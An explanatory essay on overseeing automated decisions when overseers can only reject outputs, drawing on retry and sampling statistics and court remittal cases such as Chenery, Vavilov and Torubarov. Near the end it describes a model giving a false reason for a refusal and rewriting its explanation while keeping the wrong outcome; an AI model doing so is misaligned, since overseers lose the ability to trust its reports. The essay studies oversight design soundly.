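# When overseers can only send decisions back to the system that made them

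## What it means to reject a decision without being able to replace it

Overseeing an AI system means checking what it produces and being able to act on the findings. The overseer may be a person, a court or a program. Some overseers can reject an output but cannot replace it, so the case goes back to the system that got it wrong.

Suppose a woman claims unemployment support. A model compares her form with her bank records, counts a loan from her brother as income, and refuses the claim. She appeals. An official in the appeals office sees that the money was a loan and rejects the refusal, but can't grant the claim because only the model can do that. So the same model decides again from the same form and bank records. It may grant the claim this time, but nothing in the official's rejection prevents it from counting the loan as income again.

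South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, launched in May 2020, came close to this arrangement on a national scale. It relied on automated checks of bank accounts and government databases. One test of income was whether any deposit had reached the applicant's account. Such a deposit could be a temporary loan or money meant for someone else, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley points out in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). Applicants could not explain this on appeal, because the electronic appeal process introduced in August 2021 barred any new evidence, according to the North Gauteng High Court's judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025).

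The court held the system unlawful. According to Daily Maverick (2026), one fault it found was that the appeals process repeated the same flawed verification. The law firm Fasken (2025) explains in *Breaking barriers* that the court also required the government to let applicants bring new evidence on appeal. Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the state's challenge on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled three months later. The South African system matched records and was not a language model, but the difficulty is the same, because the same facts put through the same test give the same answer.

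Rejecting a refusal amounts to granting the claim only if there are just two possible answers and the decision-maker cannot repeat the first. Usually neither condition holds. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a guide to which AI systems EU law treats as high-risk, describes a system that works out whether a person qualifies for unemployment benefit, for how long, and how much they should receive. Such a system has many possible outputs. A rejection rules out only one of them, and often not even that one, since the decision-maker may be free to reach the same answer again.

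### The powers an overseer may hold

From weakest to strongest, roughly, an overseer may be able to:

1. Reject. The overseer cancels the output without saying what should replace it. When a court does this to an official decision, lawyers call it quashing.
2. Reject with reasons. The overseer also states what was wrong, but the reasons do not bind the decision-maker.
3. Give directions. Binding instructions go back with the case, for example to treat a certain payment as a loan.
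4. Send the case to another decision-maker, which may be a different official, panel or model. Passing a case on in this way after one or more rejections is escalation.
5. Substitute. The overseer makes the decision, and it takes effect in place of the rejected one.
6. Halt the system. The overseer stops it from deciding any cases, for a time or for good.
7. Change the system. The overseer alters how it will decide in future, by retraining the model, rewriting its instructions or redesigning the process around it.

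Remittal (remand, in the United States) means sending a rejected decision back to its decision-maker to be made again. It can be combined with any of the first three powers. The order of the powers is rough because the first five act on a single case and the last two on all future cases. Halting a benefits system is drastic, but it doesn't get the claimant paid.

In Britain, one section of the *Tribunals, Courts and Enforcement Act 2007* gives the Upper Tribunal most of these powers when it hears appeals on points of law from the First-tier Tribunal. If it finds a legal error, it may set the decision aside, but must then either remit the case with directions or re-make the decision itself, making its own findings of fact if necessary. When it remits a case, it may also require different members to hear it. It did so in *GP v Secretary of State* (2015), sending a disability benefit appeal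 back, with directions, to "a completely differently constituted tribunal". An official who can only reject a model's decision has less power than the Upper Tribunal. The official can't get the equivalent of new members by running a second copy of the model either, because the copy is the same in every respect that matters.

Under the EU AI Act's oversight rule, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system with a button or something similar. Disregarding an output only rejects it, while overriding or reversing it comes close to replacing it. The rule joins the three verbs with "or" and adds "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves some room to argue that a reject button is enough. For systems that decide benefit claims, these duties begin on 2 December 2027, according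 to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

One person seldom holds all seven powers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers: a radiologist corrects one AI-written report in real time, a designer who watches many reports retrains the system, and a compliance officer can require the retraining. An overseer in the first layer who lacks the power to fix something can flag it to the second, but people there may not act on it.

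*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) holds that an effective overseer needs causal power, meaning the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. This rules out "pseudo-options", which only seem to give influence, such as a stop button that does not work. Rejecting a decision can give real influence. If an AI agent asks to delete a database and the overseer says no, the database survives, and that may be all the overseer wanted. But if the overseer cancels a wrongful refusal of a claim, the claimant still has no money until somebody or something makes the right decision. The value of a rejection therefore depends heavily on what happens while no decision is in force.

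### The loop

A case comes in as a file or a request, and the model produces an output. The overseer checks the output and either accepts it or returns the case, with or without reasons. If the overseer returns the case, the model makes a new attempt at it, called a retry, and the overseer checks that too.

The case leaves the loop when the overseer accepts an output, when it reaches a limit on attempts, when it goes to another decision-maker, or when somebody, quite possibly the claimant, gives up. The overseer can make a mistake by accepting a wrong output, which is a false acceptance, or by rejecting a right one, which needlessly sends back a finished case.

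Three things can differ between the first attempt and the retry: the model's weights, its context and the random draw.

Rejecting a model's decision does not change its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. The weights change only if someone retrains the model. This makes a model different from an official, who remembers the next time that a court overturned their earlier decision.

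The context is the text the model reads before it answers. Here it contains the claim form, the bank records and the instructions, and it may also contain the rejected decision and the overseer's reasons. If neither of those is added, the model retries with the same context it had the first time. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested small language models that act through software tools and compared several ways of handling a failed step. It found the most repetition when the software deleted the failed step from the record, which restores the context that led to the failure.

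The random draw comes from the way language models write. A model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token it knows. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token and adds it to the context for the next step. This picking is called sampling. The usual formula gives token *i* the probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

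where z_i is the token's score and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the decision hangs on a single token, only "refuse" and "grant" are in play, and "refuse" scores 2.2 points higher. At T = 1 the software picks "refuse" 90% of the time. At T = 2 the figure falls to 75%, and at T = 0.5 it rises to almost 99%. As T approaches zero it approaches 100%, and at the zero setting the software simply takes the likeliest token at every step.

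At that setting a bare retry is useless. The same weights and the same context give the same scores, the same scores give the same token, and so on to the end of the answer. The tenth attempt is a copy of the first. (Tiny rounding differences in the hardware do sometimes tip a near-tie, but nobody should rely on that as a method of correction.)

At T = 1, repeated attempts can give different answers even when nothing about the case has changed. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) notes that in its own test software, even a retry after a connection failure draws a new sample, so the run can go differently from there. In the example above, the chance that ten attempts all come out "refuse" is 0.9^10, or about 35%. But resampling can produce a right answer only if the weights and the context already give that answer some probability, and it can also produce a wrong one. If the refusal had been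 correct, each attempt would still have had a one in ten chance of granting the claim.

Multiplying probabilities like this assumes that the attempts are independent draws from one unchanging process. *The Retry Tax* (2026), which studies repeated attempts at a task, warns that resetting the prompt and workspace does not by itself show that this assumption holds. Retries that carry feedback need to be analyzed separately and in order, because each rejection changes the context of the next attempt.

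### Three places where the loop occurs

For appeals against automated decisions, *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. On that definition, a claimant succeeds once an official cancels the refusal, even if nobody has yet decided her claim correctly. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) sets a higher standard, which includes prompt and impartial reconsideration, a remedy, and access for reviewers to the information they need. For private companies, it suggests a structurally separate appeal unit, backed by an outside body to which cases can escalate.

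Coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software with little supervision, go through the loop far more often. Their overseer is usually a set of tests, small programs that run the new code and check the result. A test can fail a piece of code but cannot write a better one, so it is a nearly pure example of a reject-only overseer. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) gave agents real bugs in Python programs to fix and collected 181 failed attempts; a plain retry fixed 29.8% of them. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) set a harder task, 280 chains of 20 programming requests each, and gave every model eight independent attempts at each chain. On 44 of the chains, every model failed its first attempt. At least one model succeeded on a later attempt for 25 of those, but no model completed any of the other 19.

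The third place is the permission check, where an agent must ask a user to approve or deny an action before taking it. A denial blocks the action, and the agent may then propose another. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how users often receive so many requests that they stop paying close attention.

These settings differ in what happens if the overseer does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human who acts as a gate, whose contribution is needed for any output to take effect, from one who acts as a switch, who can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. A permission check is a gate, so nothing happens without the overseer, while an appeal is a switch, so the refusal stands. The paper's definition of a switch covers preventing, modifying and overriding an output, but the difference between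 preventing and overriding is crucial to the claimant, because preventing a wrong refusal does not grant the claim.

### A thousand claims

Suppose one model decides 1,000 benefit claims. A decision is right if it grants or refuses the claim as the rules require. On any attempt, the model has a 90% chance of being right on each of the 700 easy claims and a 5% chance on each of the 300 hard ones. These chances stay the same across attempts because the model's weights and context don't change and each attempt is an independent draw. The overseer does not know in advance which claims are hard.

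The numbers are invented, and actual cases range gradually from easy to hard, but the unevenness is real. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gave models 32 attempts at each arithmetic problem, under 320 combinations of model, number base, operation and length. In 235 combinations, every problem was solved at least once. In the other 85, some problems were never solved, and one model solved none of the base-7 multiplication problems with seven or more digits. The paper notes that 32 failures do not prove a problem is permanently out of reach, which is one reason to give the hard claims a 5% chance rather than zero.

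Uneven difficulty also changes what overseers can infer from a failure. *RetryRoute* (2026), a study of AI image editing, found that a retry succeeded only 17% to 53% as often as a first try, depending on the model and on the program that judged the images. Retries succeeded less often because the requests that came back were mostly the difficult ones, not because any model had become worse between attempts.

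## Why courts send decisions back, and how often that works

In judicial review, a person who objects to a decision by a public body asks a court to check whether the body acted lawfully. If the body acted unlawfully, the court usually quashes the decision and sends the case back to the body to decide again. The court rarely decides the case itself.

Figures in *The Value and Effects of Judicial Review* (Bondy, Platt and Sunkin, 2015), a study of cases in England and Wales, suggest that public bodies usually don't repeat a decision after a court sends it back, at least when people make the decision. The study reports that many people believe the public body will just make the same decision again, taking care to avoid the legal error.

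### Why the court doesn't simply decide

Suppose an official rather than a model had refused unemployment support to the woman whose brother lent her money. A court reviewing the refusal would consider whether the law allowed the official to count a loan as income, not whether she ought to get the support. Lawyers call this reviewing the lawfulness of a decision rather than its merits.

So a ruling that the official applied the wrong test doesn't establish that she is entitled to payment. She may have savings above the limit, or she may have turned down a job. The official may never have checked either, having already found a reason to refuse. Rock and Weeks point out in *Getting What You Want from Admin Law* that proving a decision was unlawful does not necessarily bring a remedy that meets the applicant's needs.

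The main argument for remittal is constitutional, because a court that substitutes its own answer takes over a power that the legislature gave to the official. Murray, in *Remedial Discretion in the Vavilov Era and the Theoretical Foundations*, also argues from expertise and efficiency. An official who handles similar claims every day knows how the rules fit together, has the file, and can ask the claimant for a missing document, while judges see mainly what the parties choose to put before them.

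Murray also sees remittal as a second chance for decision-makers to justify themselves. On this view, officials' authority depends partly on the reasons they give, so a properly explained refusal is better than a badly explained one. A better explanation probably helps a claimant who wants to know why she lost, but it is less help to one who can't pay her rent.

### The English and Canadian rules

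In England and Wales, the main provision is section 31 of the Senior Courts Act 1981, which Kohli and Calzavara (2026), in *Remedies in Judicial Review*, set out. Under subsection (5), when the High Court quashes a decision it may send the matter back with a direction to reconsider it and decide in accordance with the court's findings. Alternatively, it may substitute its own decision. Subsection (5A) allows substitution only if:

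- a court or tribunal made the original decision,
- the High Court quashed it for an error of law, and
- without the error, only one decision would have been possible.

Under the looser test in the original Civil Procedure Rule 54.19, in *Part 54 Judicial Review*, the court could take the decision itself if it saw no purpose in sending the matter back, subject to any statutory provision. According to a note under the rule, the court might not have this power where a statute gave the decision to a particular person or body.

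Under the present wording, the High Court cannot use this power to replace the decision of a minister, a local council or a benefits office, even when the right answer is obvious. It can still make a mandatory order, which compels an authority to act. But in *Imam*, a case against Croydon council, the UK Supreme Court said that such an order "makes the court the primary actor", whereas quashing a decision leaves the authority to use its own judgment.

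Courts do not send back every unlawful decision. Since 2015 the High Court has had to refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the applicant would have ended up in much the same position without the unlawful conduct, unless there are reasons of exceptional public interest. Before then, judges could refuse a remedy when the error clearly made no difference. Bell's *Remedies in Judicial Review* explains that Parliament turned that option into something close to a duty and lowered the threshold from inevitability to high likelihood. English judges therefore have to guess how a second decision would turn out before they can order one.

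Canada's rule comes from *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to undercover Russian spies. An official decided that he was not a Canadian citizen, because the law excludes some children of foreign governments' employees. The Supreme Court of Canada found this reading of the law unreasonable. It also said that a court that finds a decision unreasonable should usually return the case to the decision-maker, who can then reconsider it with the benefit of the court's reasons.

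The Supreme Court named two main exceptions. A court need not send a case back if the outcome is inevitable, or if doing so would start an "endless merry-go-round" of reviews and reconsiderations. Torubarov, a Hungarian asylum case, illustrates that danger. Judges may also consider delay, urgency, cost, fairness to the parties, and whether the decision-maker has already had a real opportunity to address the point. Vavilov's own case fell under the inevitability exception, and the court declared him a citizen.

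Exceptions are common. Glover Berger, in *Remedies for Unreasonable Administrative Action After Vavilov*, found that in the five years after *Vavilov* the Supreme Court remitted only one case in which it had held a decision unreasonable. The court hears few cases, and several of these depended on the meaning of a statute, so the count is a poor guide to what lower courts do. But lower courts have also declined to remit decisions, sometimes because of the claimant's age or health or the decision's importance to the claimant.

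In *Pepa v. Canada* (2025), the court replaced one part of a decision and sent back the rest. Dorinela Pepa arrived in Canada in 2018 with a permanent resident visa and told officers that she had recently married, which disqualified her from entering as a dependent child. Her visa had expired by the time of her hearing. Officials ordered her removal and barred her from Canada for five years. The law gives a right of appeal to a foreign national who "holds" a permanent resident visa, and the immigration appeal body ruled that she no longer held one.

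A majority of the Supreme Court found that conclusion unreasonable. It held that the provision had only one reasonable reading, under which the visa has to be valid when the person arrives. That gave Pepa her right of appeal. The court then sent her appeal back to the appeal body, which still had to decide whether she could stay.

Glover Berger thinks the court should also have sent back the question about the visa. Finding one interpretation unreasonable does not rule out every other, and in her view the majority dealt with the alternatives only afterwards, by answering the question afresh. She argues that it also failed to test its own reading properly. A visa might expire during the journey to Canada because of events beyond the holder's control, and the same Act uses the word "hold" elsewhere. A mistake about what a statute means would affect every later case.

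Justice Rowe, who dissented on this point, would have sent the question back because the appeal body knew the rest of the Act better. Murray is more sympathetic to the majority. She suspects that the grave consequences for Pepa influenced its choice, though she wishes the court had said so. If the appeal body would have noticed something the judges missed, sending the question back would have produced a better answer, but it would also have added to the delay, seven years after Pepa's arrival.

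### Chenery wins, and then loses

The leading American case on remittal, *SEC v. Chenery*, reached the Supreme Court twice. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had to approve the reorganization of a utility holding company. While the SEC was considering the plans, the company's managers, including C. T. Chenery, bought some of its preferred shares. Under the plan, holders of these shares would receive shares in the reorganized company.

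The SEC refused to let the managers convert the shares they had bought, though it did not find that they had committed fraud. It would approve the plan only if the managers gave up those shares for what they had paid, plus interest. It relied on what it took to be established court rulings about the duties of company directors.

In 1943 the Supreme Court held that those rulings did not support the order. The SEC's lawyers offered other justifications, drawing on the agency's experience with reorganizations. The court refused to uphold the order on those grounds because the SEC had not relied on them when it made the decision, and it sent the case back. That courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency actually gave became a basic principle of American administrative law.

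The SEC then made the same order again, this time basing it on its own experience and on the statute's requirement that reorganizations be fair. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld it, so Chenery and the other managers didn't get their new shares, even though they had won the earlier case. Justice Jackson protested in dissent that the court was now approving the identical order it had held invalid four years earlier.

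Most lawyers would nonetheless say that remittal worked. The 1943 decision held only that the SEC had not given a lawful reason for taking away the managers' shares, not that the managers were entitled to them. Congress had asked the SEC to judge whether the plan was fair, but the SEC had instead applied what it thought was judge-made law. After the remittal, it made the judgment Congress had asked for. The principle also has some value when nobody sues, since an agency that must defend its stated grounds has a reason to think about them before it acts.

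The SEC replaced the reason the court had rejected but kept the outcome. That did no harm if the original order was fair to investors, but if it was unfair, two trips to the Supreme Court did not correct it. An overseer who returns a case because the *answer* is wrong needs more than a procedure that guarantees a better explanation, and an overseer who can only reject cannot tell the decision-maker whether the answer or the explanation was at fault.

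An Australian case followed a similar path. In 2025, a court set aside a tribunal's decision about a cancelled visa and sent the case back to the tribunal (Owens, 2026). The tribunal decided it again that September, the applicant returned to court, and Justice Owens dismissed the challenge in February 2026.

### Directions, and what happens when a board ignores them

A court can reduce the risk that the decision-maker will repeat its error by sending directions back with the case. If the decision-maker doesn't follow them, its new decision is unlawful for that reason alone. A long Canadian dispute about television royalties shows how this duty works and how much delay a breach can cause.

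Canadian cable and satellite companies may carry distant television signals if they pay royalties to the copyright owners, and the Copyright Board sets the rates. In 2019 the Board fixed the rates for 2014 to 2018. In 2021 the Federal Court of Appeal found two errors in the Board's calculation. The Board had left out some payment data and had used a profit margin of 25%, although the expert evidence it relied on supported only 10%. The court set the decision aside "only to the extent of" these errors.

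The copyright owners asked the court to correct the numbers itself. The court agreed that the corrections were straightforward. But the sums were large and it had not heard what the cable and satellite companies thought of the owners' calculation, so it sent the case back and trusted the Board to act quickly.

The Board took almost two and a half years. It put in the missing data, but it also made two changes to the payment figures that nobody had raised in court, removing some payments that it thought it had counted twice and adding others that it had overlooked. It justified these changes by saying that it should not "purposefully ignore apparent errors". It used a 10% profit margin for Canadian services, as the court had required, but for American services it went through the evidence again and restored the 25%.

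The owners went back to court and won. In *Copyright Collective of Canada v. Bell Canada*, Justice Locke (2025) asked what the court had directed and whether the Board had done it. Only the instructions in the formal judgment bind the decision-maker, though the longer reasons that accompany it help to interpret them. Here the judgment allowed the Board to reopen only the two errors and gave it no choice about the margin. Locke concluded that the Board had read the judgment as the Board wished it to be.

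This time the court directed the Copyright Board of Canada to issue a tariff at specified rates, instead of leaving the calculation to the Board. For large systems, the rates rose from $1.06 per subscriber per month in 2014 to $1.38 in 2018. The companies accepted that the court could do this if they lost, and they did not dispute the owners' arithmetic. The Board issued its new decision on 20 June 2025, six weeks after the judgment.

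The companies asked the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal, and the court refused in May 2026, according to its record of the proceedings (*Bell Canada, et al. v. Copyright Collective of Canada, et al*). Less than a month later, the Federal Court of Appeal again sent a retransmission case back to the Copyright Board (The Wire Report, *Appeals court asks Copyright Board to take another look at TV re-transmission*, 2026).

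The Board's argument deserves some sympathy, because it may well have counted some payments twice, and the court never decided whether it had. A narrow direction stops the decision-maker from reopening settled questions and bringing back the rejected answer, but a broad one lets it fix mistakes the overseer missed. The court finally settled the copyright owners' rates by specifying the numbers itself.

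### Sending the case to different people

A court that doubts the people who made a decision can require others to decide the case. In *Pillay v Minister for Immigration and Citizenship*, Collier, McDonald and Longbottom (2026) quashed an Australian tribunal's decision and ordered the tribunal, "differently constituted", to decide again according to law.

British employment judges have a standard set of considerations for this choice. They come from *Sinclair Roche and Temperley v. Heard* (2004), in which two former partners of a London law firm had complained of sex discrimination. The Employment Appeal Tribunal listed six factors:

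1. Proportionality. A fresh hearing before new people costs money and causes distress, which may be out of proportion to what is at stake.
2. The passage of time. The original tribunal may no longer remember the evidence.
3. Bias or partiality. A case should not return to a tribunal that has shown either.
4. A totally flawed decision. If the first hearing went wrong throughout, the parties can have little confidence in a second one before the same people.
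5. A second bite. A tribunal that has made up its mind about everything may find it hard to change, and may be tempted to defend its first result.
6. Professionalism. Unless something suggests otherwise, the appeal tribunal should assume that the original members can take its criticism seriously and think again.

The factors on the list are unweighted and often conflict. The original members already know the evidence, so sending the case back to them saves time and money, but they have also already reached a conclusion. If they only failed to deal with one point, it usually makes sense to let them finish. If they reached firm views on every issue in a flawed way, it is safer to use new members.

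Much of this applies poorly to a model. Rerunning a model takes little effort, and the evidence is still available to it if the file is in its context. Courts presume that a tribunal will professionally reconsider its decision because its members have training and experience, and because their reputation for fairness matters to their careers. An overseer can't rely on that presumption with a model, so it has to measure how often the model changes a wrong answer after a rejection.

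### Do claimants end up better off?

The evidence is fairly thin, but it suggests that remittal often leads to a different result. In Australia, Creyke and McMillan (2004), in *Judicial review outcomes* and a book chapter of the same year, examined what applicants eventually got after successful court challenges. They found, as Bondy and colleagues report, that the applicant eventually got a favorable result in about 60% of cases in which the Federal Court had set aside an agency's decision.

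Bondy and colleagues also cite a 1990 American study by Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott, which found that remands to federal agencies led to major changes in the challenger's favor 40% of the time. Requiring a major change is a stricter test than requiring a favorable outcome, so the gap between 40% and the Australian figure of 60% does not show that Australian agencies were more willing to change their decisions.

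The English study by Bondy and colleagues began with 502 judicial review cases that reached a final hearing between July 2010 and February 2012. The researchers sent questionnaires to the claimants' solicitors in 407 of these cases and received 198 back. They also interviewed lawyers from some of the cases and checked published sources for what happened after the judgment.

Claimants had won 100 of the 198 cases, counting those who succeeded only on appeal. In 43 of the 100, the court had quashed a decision or declared it unlawful. Nine of these 43 were still waiting for a new decision when the solicitors replied. In the other 34, the public body decided in the claimant's favor 30 times and made substantially the same decision again four times.

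In the 34 cases with a known outcome, 88% of claimants eventually received a favorable decision. Counting the nine unresolved cases as losses lowers that figure to 70%, and counting them as wins raises it to 91%. The sample is also small, so a conventional 95% confidence interval around the 88% runs from about 73% to 95%.

The benefits were often substantial. Claimants kept their respite care, got out of detention, received a police injury pension or obtained a fresh inquest. But the information came mostly from the lawyers who had won the cases, and they may have overstated the benefits. Fewer than a quarter of the public bodies' solicitors returned questionnaires, so the researchers had little to check the winning lawyers' accounts against.

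A more serious problem is that these cases are not a random sample of bad decisions. Each claimant had found a lawyer, gone to a final hearing and won, whereas many other disputes settle early. Housing and homelessness cases made up about a quarter of claims in earlier research but only 2% of the judgments in this study. The sample also predates the 2015 rule that judges must refuse a remedy if the outcome would very likely have been the same. That rule should raise the success rate after remittal, because it removes some of the cases in which remittal was least likely to change the outcome.

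A court sends back cases in which it has found a specific error, and correcting that error may be enough to change the result. Selection worked in the opposite direction in *RetryRoute*'s image-editing tests, where the requests that came back were mostly the ones that were hard for the models. An 88% success rate in court is therefore no reason to expect a similar rate when a model retries. A single percentage also doesn't show how many rounds a claimant went through, and American veterans' claims often go through several.

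Bondy and colleagues give several reasons why public bodies changed their decisions. Some reconsidered in light of the judgment. In other cases, circumstances had changed or new information had come in. Some bodies may have given way to avoid more litigation, and some may have accepted that they had been wrong. The researchers could not determine how common each reason was. This matters for AI because new information can change a model's answer, but the prospect of another expensive lawsuit can't unless it persuades the people who run the model to step in.

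Some authorities changed course after winning. One council that had successfully defended cuts to its care budget called the challenge "unjustified and unsuccessful", but then reviewed its procedure, trained its decision-makers and dropped some of the cuts. In 41 of the 103 cases that claimants lost, their solicitors reported at least one tangible benefit. Judicial review therefore works partly because people in an organization notice a complaint and wonder whether it has a point. When a model retries a single claim, that doesn't change how it handles the next claimant's.

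### What remittal takes for granted

Courts rarely supervise what happens after they send a case back. Kohli and Calzavara quote a 2023 case about the care of unaccompanied child asylum seekers in Kent, in which Mr Justice Chamberlain said that a public authority "can in general be trusted to comply with the judgment". He ordered a further hearing to check compliance, but stressed that this was unusual. That trust depends on assumptions about the decision-maker, any of which may be false of a deployed model.

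Most basically, sending a decision back depends on the decision-maker reading the judgment. An official who has to decide the case again will normally have the judgment available, but a model receives the overseer's reasons only if the software adds them to its context. This is easy to arrange if the overseer can write reasons and the people who run the system pass them on.

The judgment also has to bind whoever makes the new decision. A department that uses a model to decide claims has a legal duty to obey the court, and its managers have reputations and budgets to protect. The model has none of these, and it receives the court's direction as more text in its context. That text may make the required answer much more likely, but it doesn't rule out other answers. Even the Copyright Board, which had a legal duty, expert staff and a clear judgment, restored a figure that the court had rejected.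 A department using a model would have to check each new decision against the direction and have some way of enforcing it other than another rejection.

Another difference is that officials can change their minds by reading the file more carefully, talking to a colleague, or realizing that they had misunderstood the rule. With a deployed model, only the context and the random draw can change. A well-explained rejection may be enough if the model already has the relevant knowledge and merely overlooked something. But if it consistently mistakes loans for income, telling it to "reconsider" gives it little information for correcting the error.

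Finally, judicial review depends on decision-makers giving their real reasons. The *Chenery* principle, under which a court judges a decision on its stated grounds, makes little sense if the real grounds were different. Officials sometimes write misleading reasons, but a court can order them to disclose documents or give evidence. A language model generates its explanation by the same process as its decision, and nothing guarantees that the explanation describes the computation behind the decision. The model may refuse the woman's claim because a deposit appeared in her account, then give her savings as the reason.

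If the overseer rejects that paragraph, the model can write a better one and leave the refusal in place. The SEC also kept its order and gave new reasons, but it examined the question again. The model may skip that step, and the overseer may not be able to tell from a close reading of the new reasons. A better test is to change one fact at a time, such as removing the brother's deposit from the bank records, and see whether the decision changes.

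## When the rejected decision comes back and the court decides instead

Between 2014 and 2017, Hungary's asylum office refused to protect the same man three times. A court annulled the first two refusals, but by the second annulment Hungarian law no longer allowed it to grant him protection itself. In *Alekszij Torubarov v Bevándorlási és Menekültügyi Hivatal* (2019), the Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, ruled that the Hungarian court had to grant protection anyway if the office had disregarded the court's earlier judgment.

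### Three refusals

Alekszij Torubarov was a Russian businessman who belonged to an opposition party. Russia had brought several criminal cases against him since 2008. He moved to Austria and then to the Czech Republic, which extradited him to Russia in May 2013. The authorities there charged him again but released him to prepare his defense. On 9 December 2013 he crossed illegally into Hungary, where the police arrested him, and he applied for asylum the same day.

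The asylum office refused Torubarov protection on 15 August 2014 because it thought persecution unlikely. On 6 May 2015 a court in Pécs annulled the refusal. It found that the office had contradicted itself, overlooked some facts and assessed others in a biased way. The court did not decide whether Torubarov needed protection, but it gave the office detailed guidance on what to examine.

Hungarian judges could grant asylum themselves until 15 September 2015, when a law on "mass immigration" came into force and removed that power. From then on, a court that found an asylum refusal unlawful could only annul it and order the immigration office to start again. The rule also applied to cases already under way.

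The office refused Torubarov again on 22 June 2016. It had looked at corruption, prisons and the justice system in Russia, as the court had told it to, and concluded that he would get a fair hearing there. It also relied on a partly classified statement from a Hungarian security agency, which considered his presence a threat to national security. On 25 February 2017 the court annulled this refusal too. This time it found that he had good reason to fear persecution, and that the facts in the security agency's statement supported his claim. It concluded that Hungary had to protect him unless someone proved that he threatened public security.

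On 15 May 2017 the office refused Torubarov a third time. It dropped the security argument but repeated that he had not shown a risk of political persecution. He went back to the court and asked it to grant him protection itself. In September the court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law gave it that power, which Hungarian law had taken away.

### The "ping-pong" opinion

Before the Court of Justice rules on an important case, one of its advocates general usually gives an independent opinion. Bobek (2019) began *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek* with the history of table tennis and explained that Czech lawyers use "procedural ping-pong" for cases that courts and officials keep sending back to each other.

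The Hungarian government defended the 2015 law by arguing that asylum cases need specialist knowledge, and that leaving the final decision to one office keeps decisions uniform, since nobody can appeal against the court's judgment. Bobek found neither argument convincing. After the change, Hungarian courts could still replace official decisions about adoption and child custody, which are hardly simpler than asylum cases. And a country that wants its courts to rule consistently can create a higher court to hear appeals.

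The parties also disagreed about how far a judgment binds the office. Hungarian law required the office to follow both the court's order and its reasons. The government took this to mean that the court could tell the office which facts to examine and how to interpret the law, but couldn't decide the outcome.

Bobek's answer is useful for any system that sends decisions back to whoever made them. He argued that each judgment narrows what the office may decide. The office cannot reopen a question that the court has settled, but it may still decide whatever the court left open, and in asylum cases it must take account of new facts. It must also act in good faith, and can't use a trivial new fact as an excuse to return to its old answer. The 2015 judgment left open whether Torubarov needed protection, and the 2017 judgment settled that question.

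The court had no way to make the office respect that. It could not fine the office or order it to grant asylum. It could only annul the third refusal, after which the office could issue a fourth.

### When the court must decide

The Court of Justice reached the same conclusion as Bobek on 29 July 2019, more than five and a half years after Torubarov had applied. It did not require every EU country to let its judges grant asylum. A country may still have its courts send cases back, provided that the office decides again quickly and follows the court's assessment. A court must substitute its own decision only if:

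1. it has already examined all the relevant facts and law, as they stood at the time of its judgment, and found that the applicant must receive protection on the ground he relied on;
2. the office has then made a contrary decision; and
3. the office has not established that anything new has arisen that justifies a fresh assessment.

If these conditions hold, the court must grant the protection and set aside any national law that forbids it from doing so. The Court of Justice left it to the Hungarian court to check whether they held in Torubarov's case. The conditions do not include a minimum number of refusals. Bobek wrote that the trigger was "not about numbers, but about quality", so a court may step in the first time an office disregards its judgment.

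A court that has only found a flaw in the office's reasons does not meet the first condition. In its 2015 judgment, for example, the court told the office to investigate properly, and the office investigated further and refused again. The second refusal was unlawful, but it didn't contradict the 2015 judgment, because the court had not found that Torubarov was entitled to protection. The first *Chenery* judgment also left the outcome open.

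The same distinction applies to the woman whose brother lent her money. Suppose the appeals official writes that the model's explanation ignores the loan. If the model refuses her again and explains why it counts loans as income, it has answered the criticism, even if it answers badly. But suppose the official checks her savings, her job search and everything else the rules require, and writes that she qualifies. A second refusal on the same file would contradict the official's finding about the answer itself. An official who wants to be able to step in next time therefore has to make these checks at the first rejection.

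Bobek's test is slightly looser than the Court of Justice's wording, which requires a finding that the applicant is entitled to protection. He would let a court step in when the office disregards any "clear assessment" in the earlier judgment, which might include cases where the earlier court settled one question and left others open. The Court of Justice's stricter test is safer, because an official who is right about the loan may know nothing about her savings.

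### An order that leaves one lawful answer

The High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, dealt with a stubborn minister differently in *Plaintiff S297/2013 v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2015). It left the decision with him but told him what he had to decide.

The applicant had reached Christmas Island by sea in May 2012 without a visa. People who arrive this way can't apply for one unless the minister lets them, and he let this man apply in September. An official refused the application in February 2013. In May a tribunal sent it back with a direction that the man was a refugee to whom Australia owed protection. The minister then made no decision for more than a year. In July 2014, after the man had gone to the High Court, the minister agreed to a writ of mandamus, an order to perform a legal duty. It required him to decide the application according to law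 or explain why he had not.

On 17 July the minister refused the visa. His only reason was that giving permanent protection to anyone who had arrived by sea without permission was against the national interest. In February 2015 the High Court held that this was not a lawful reason. Parliament had already set the consequences of arriving that way, and the minister could not add a penalty to them.

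The court then issued a peremptory mandamus ordering the minister to grant the visa. This kind of order doesn't let the recipient explain why the duty remains undone instead of carrying it out. Everyone agreed that the man met all the other requirements, and nothing relevant to them had changed. The minister had also had a chance to give any other reason for refusing, and the court saw no cause to give him a second. vLex's *Two wrongs do not always make a writ*, a law firm's note on the case, points out that such orders are exceptional.

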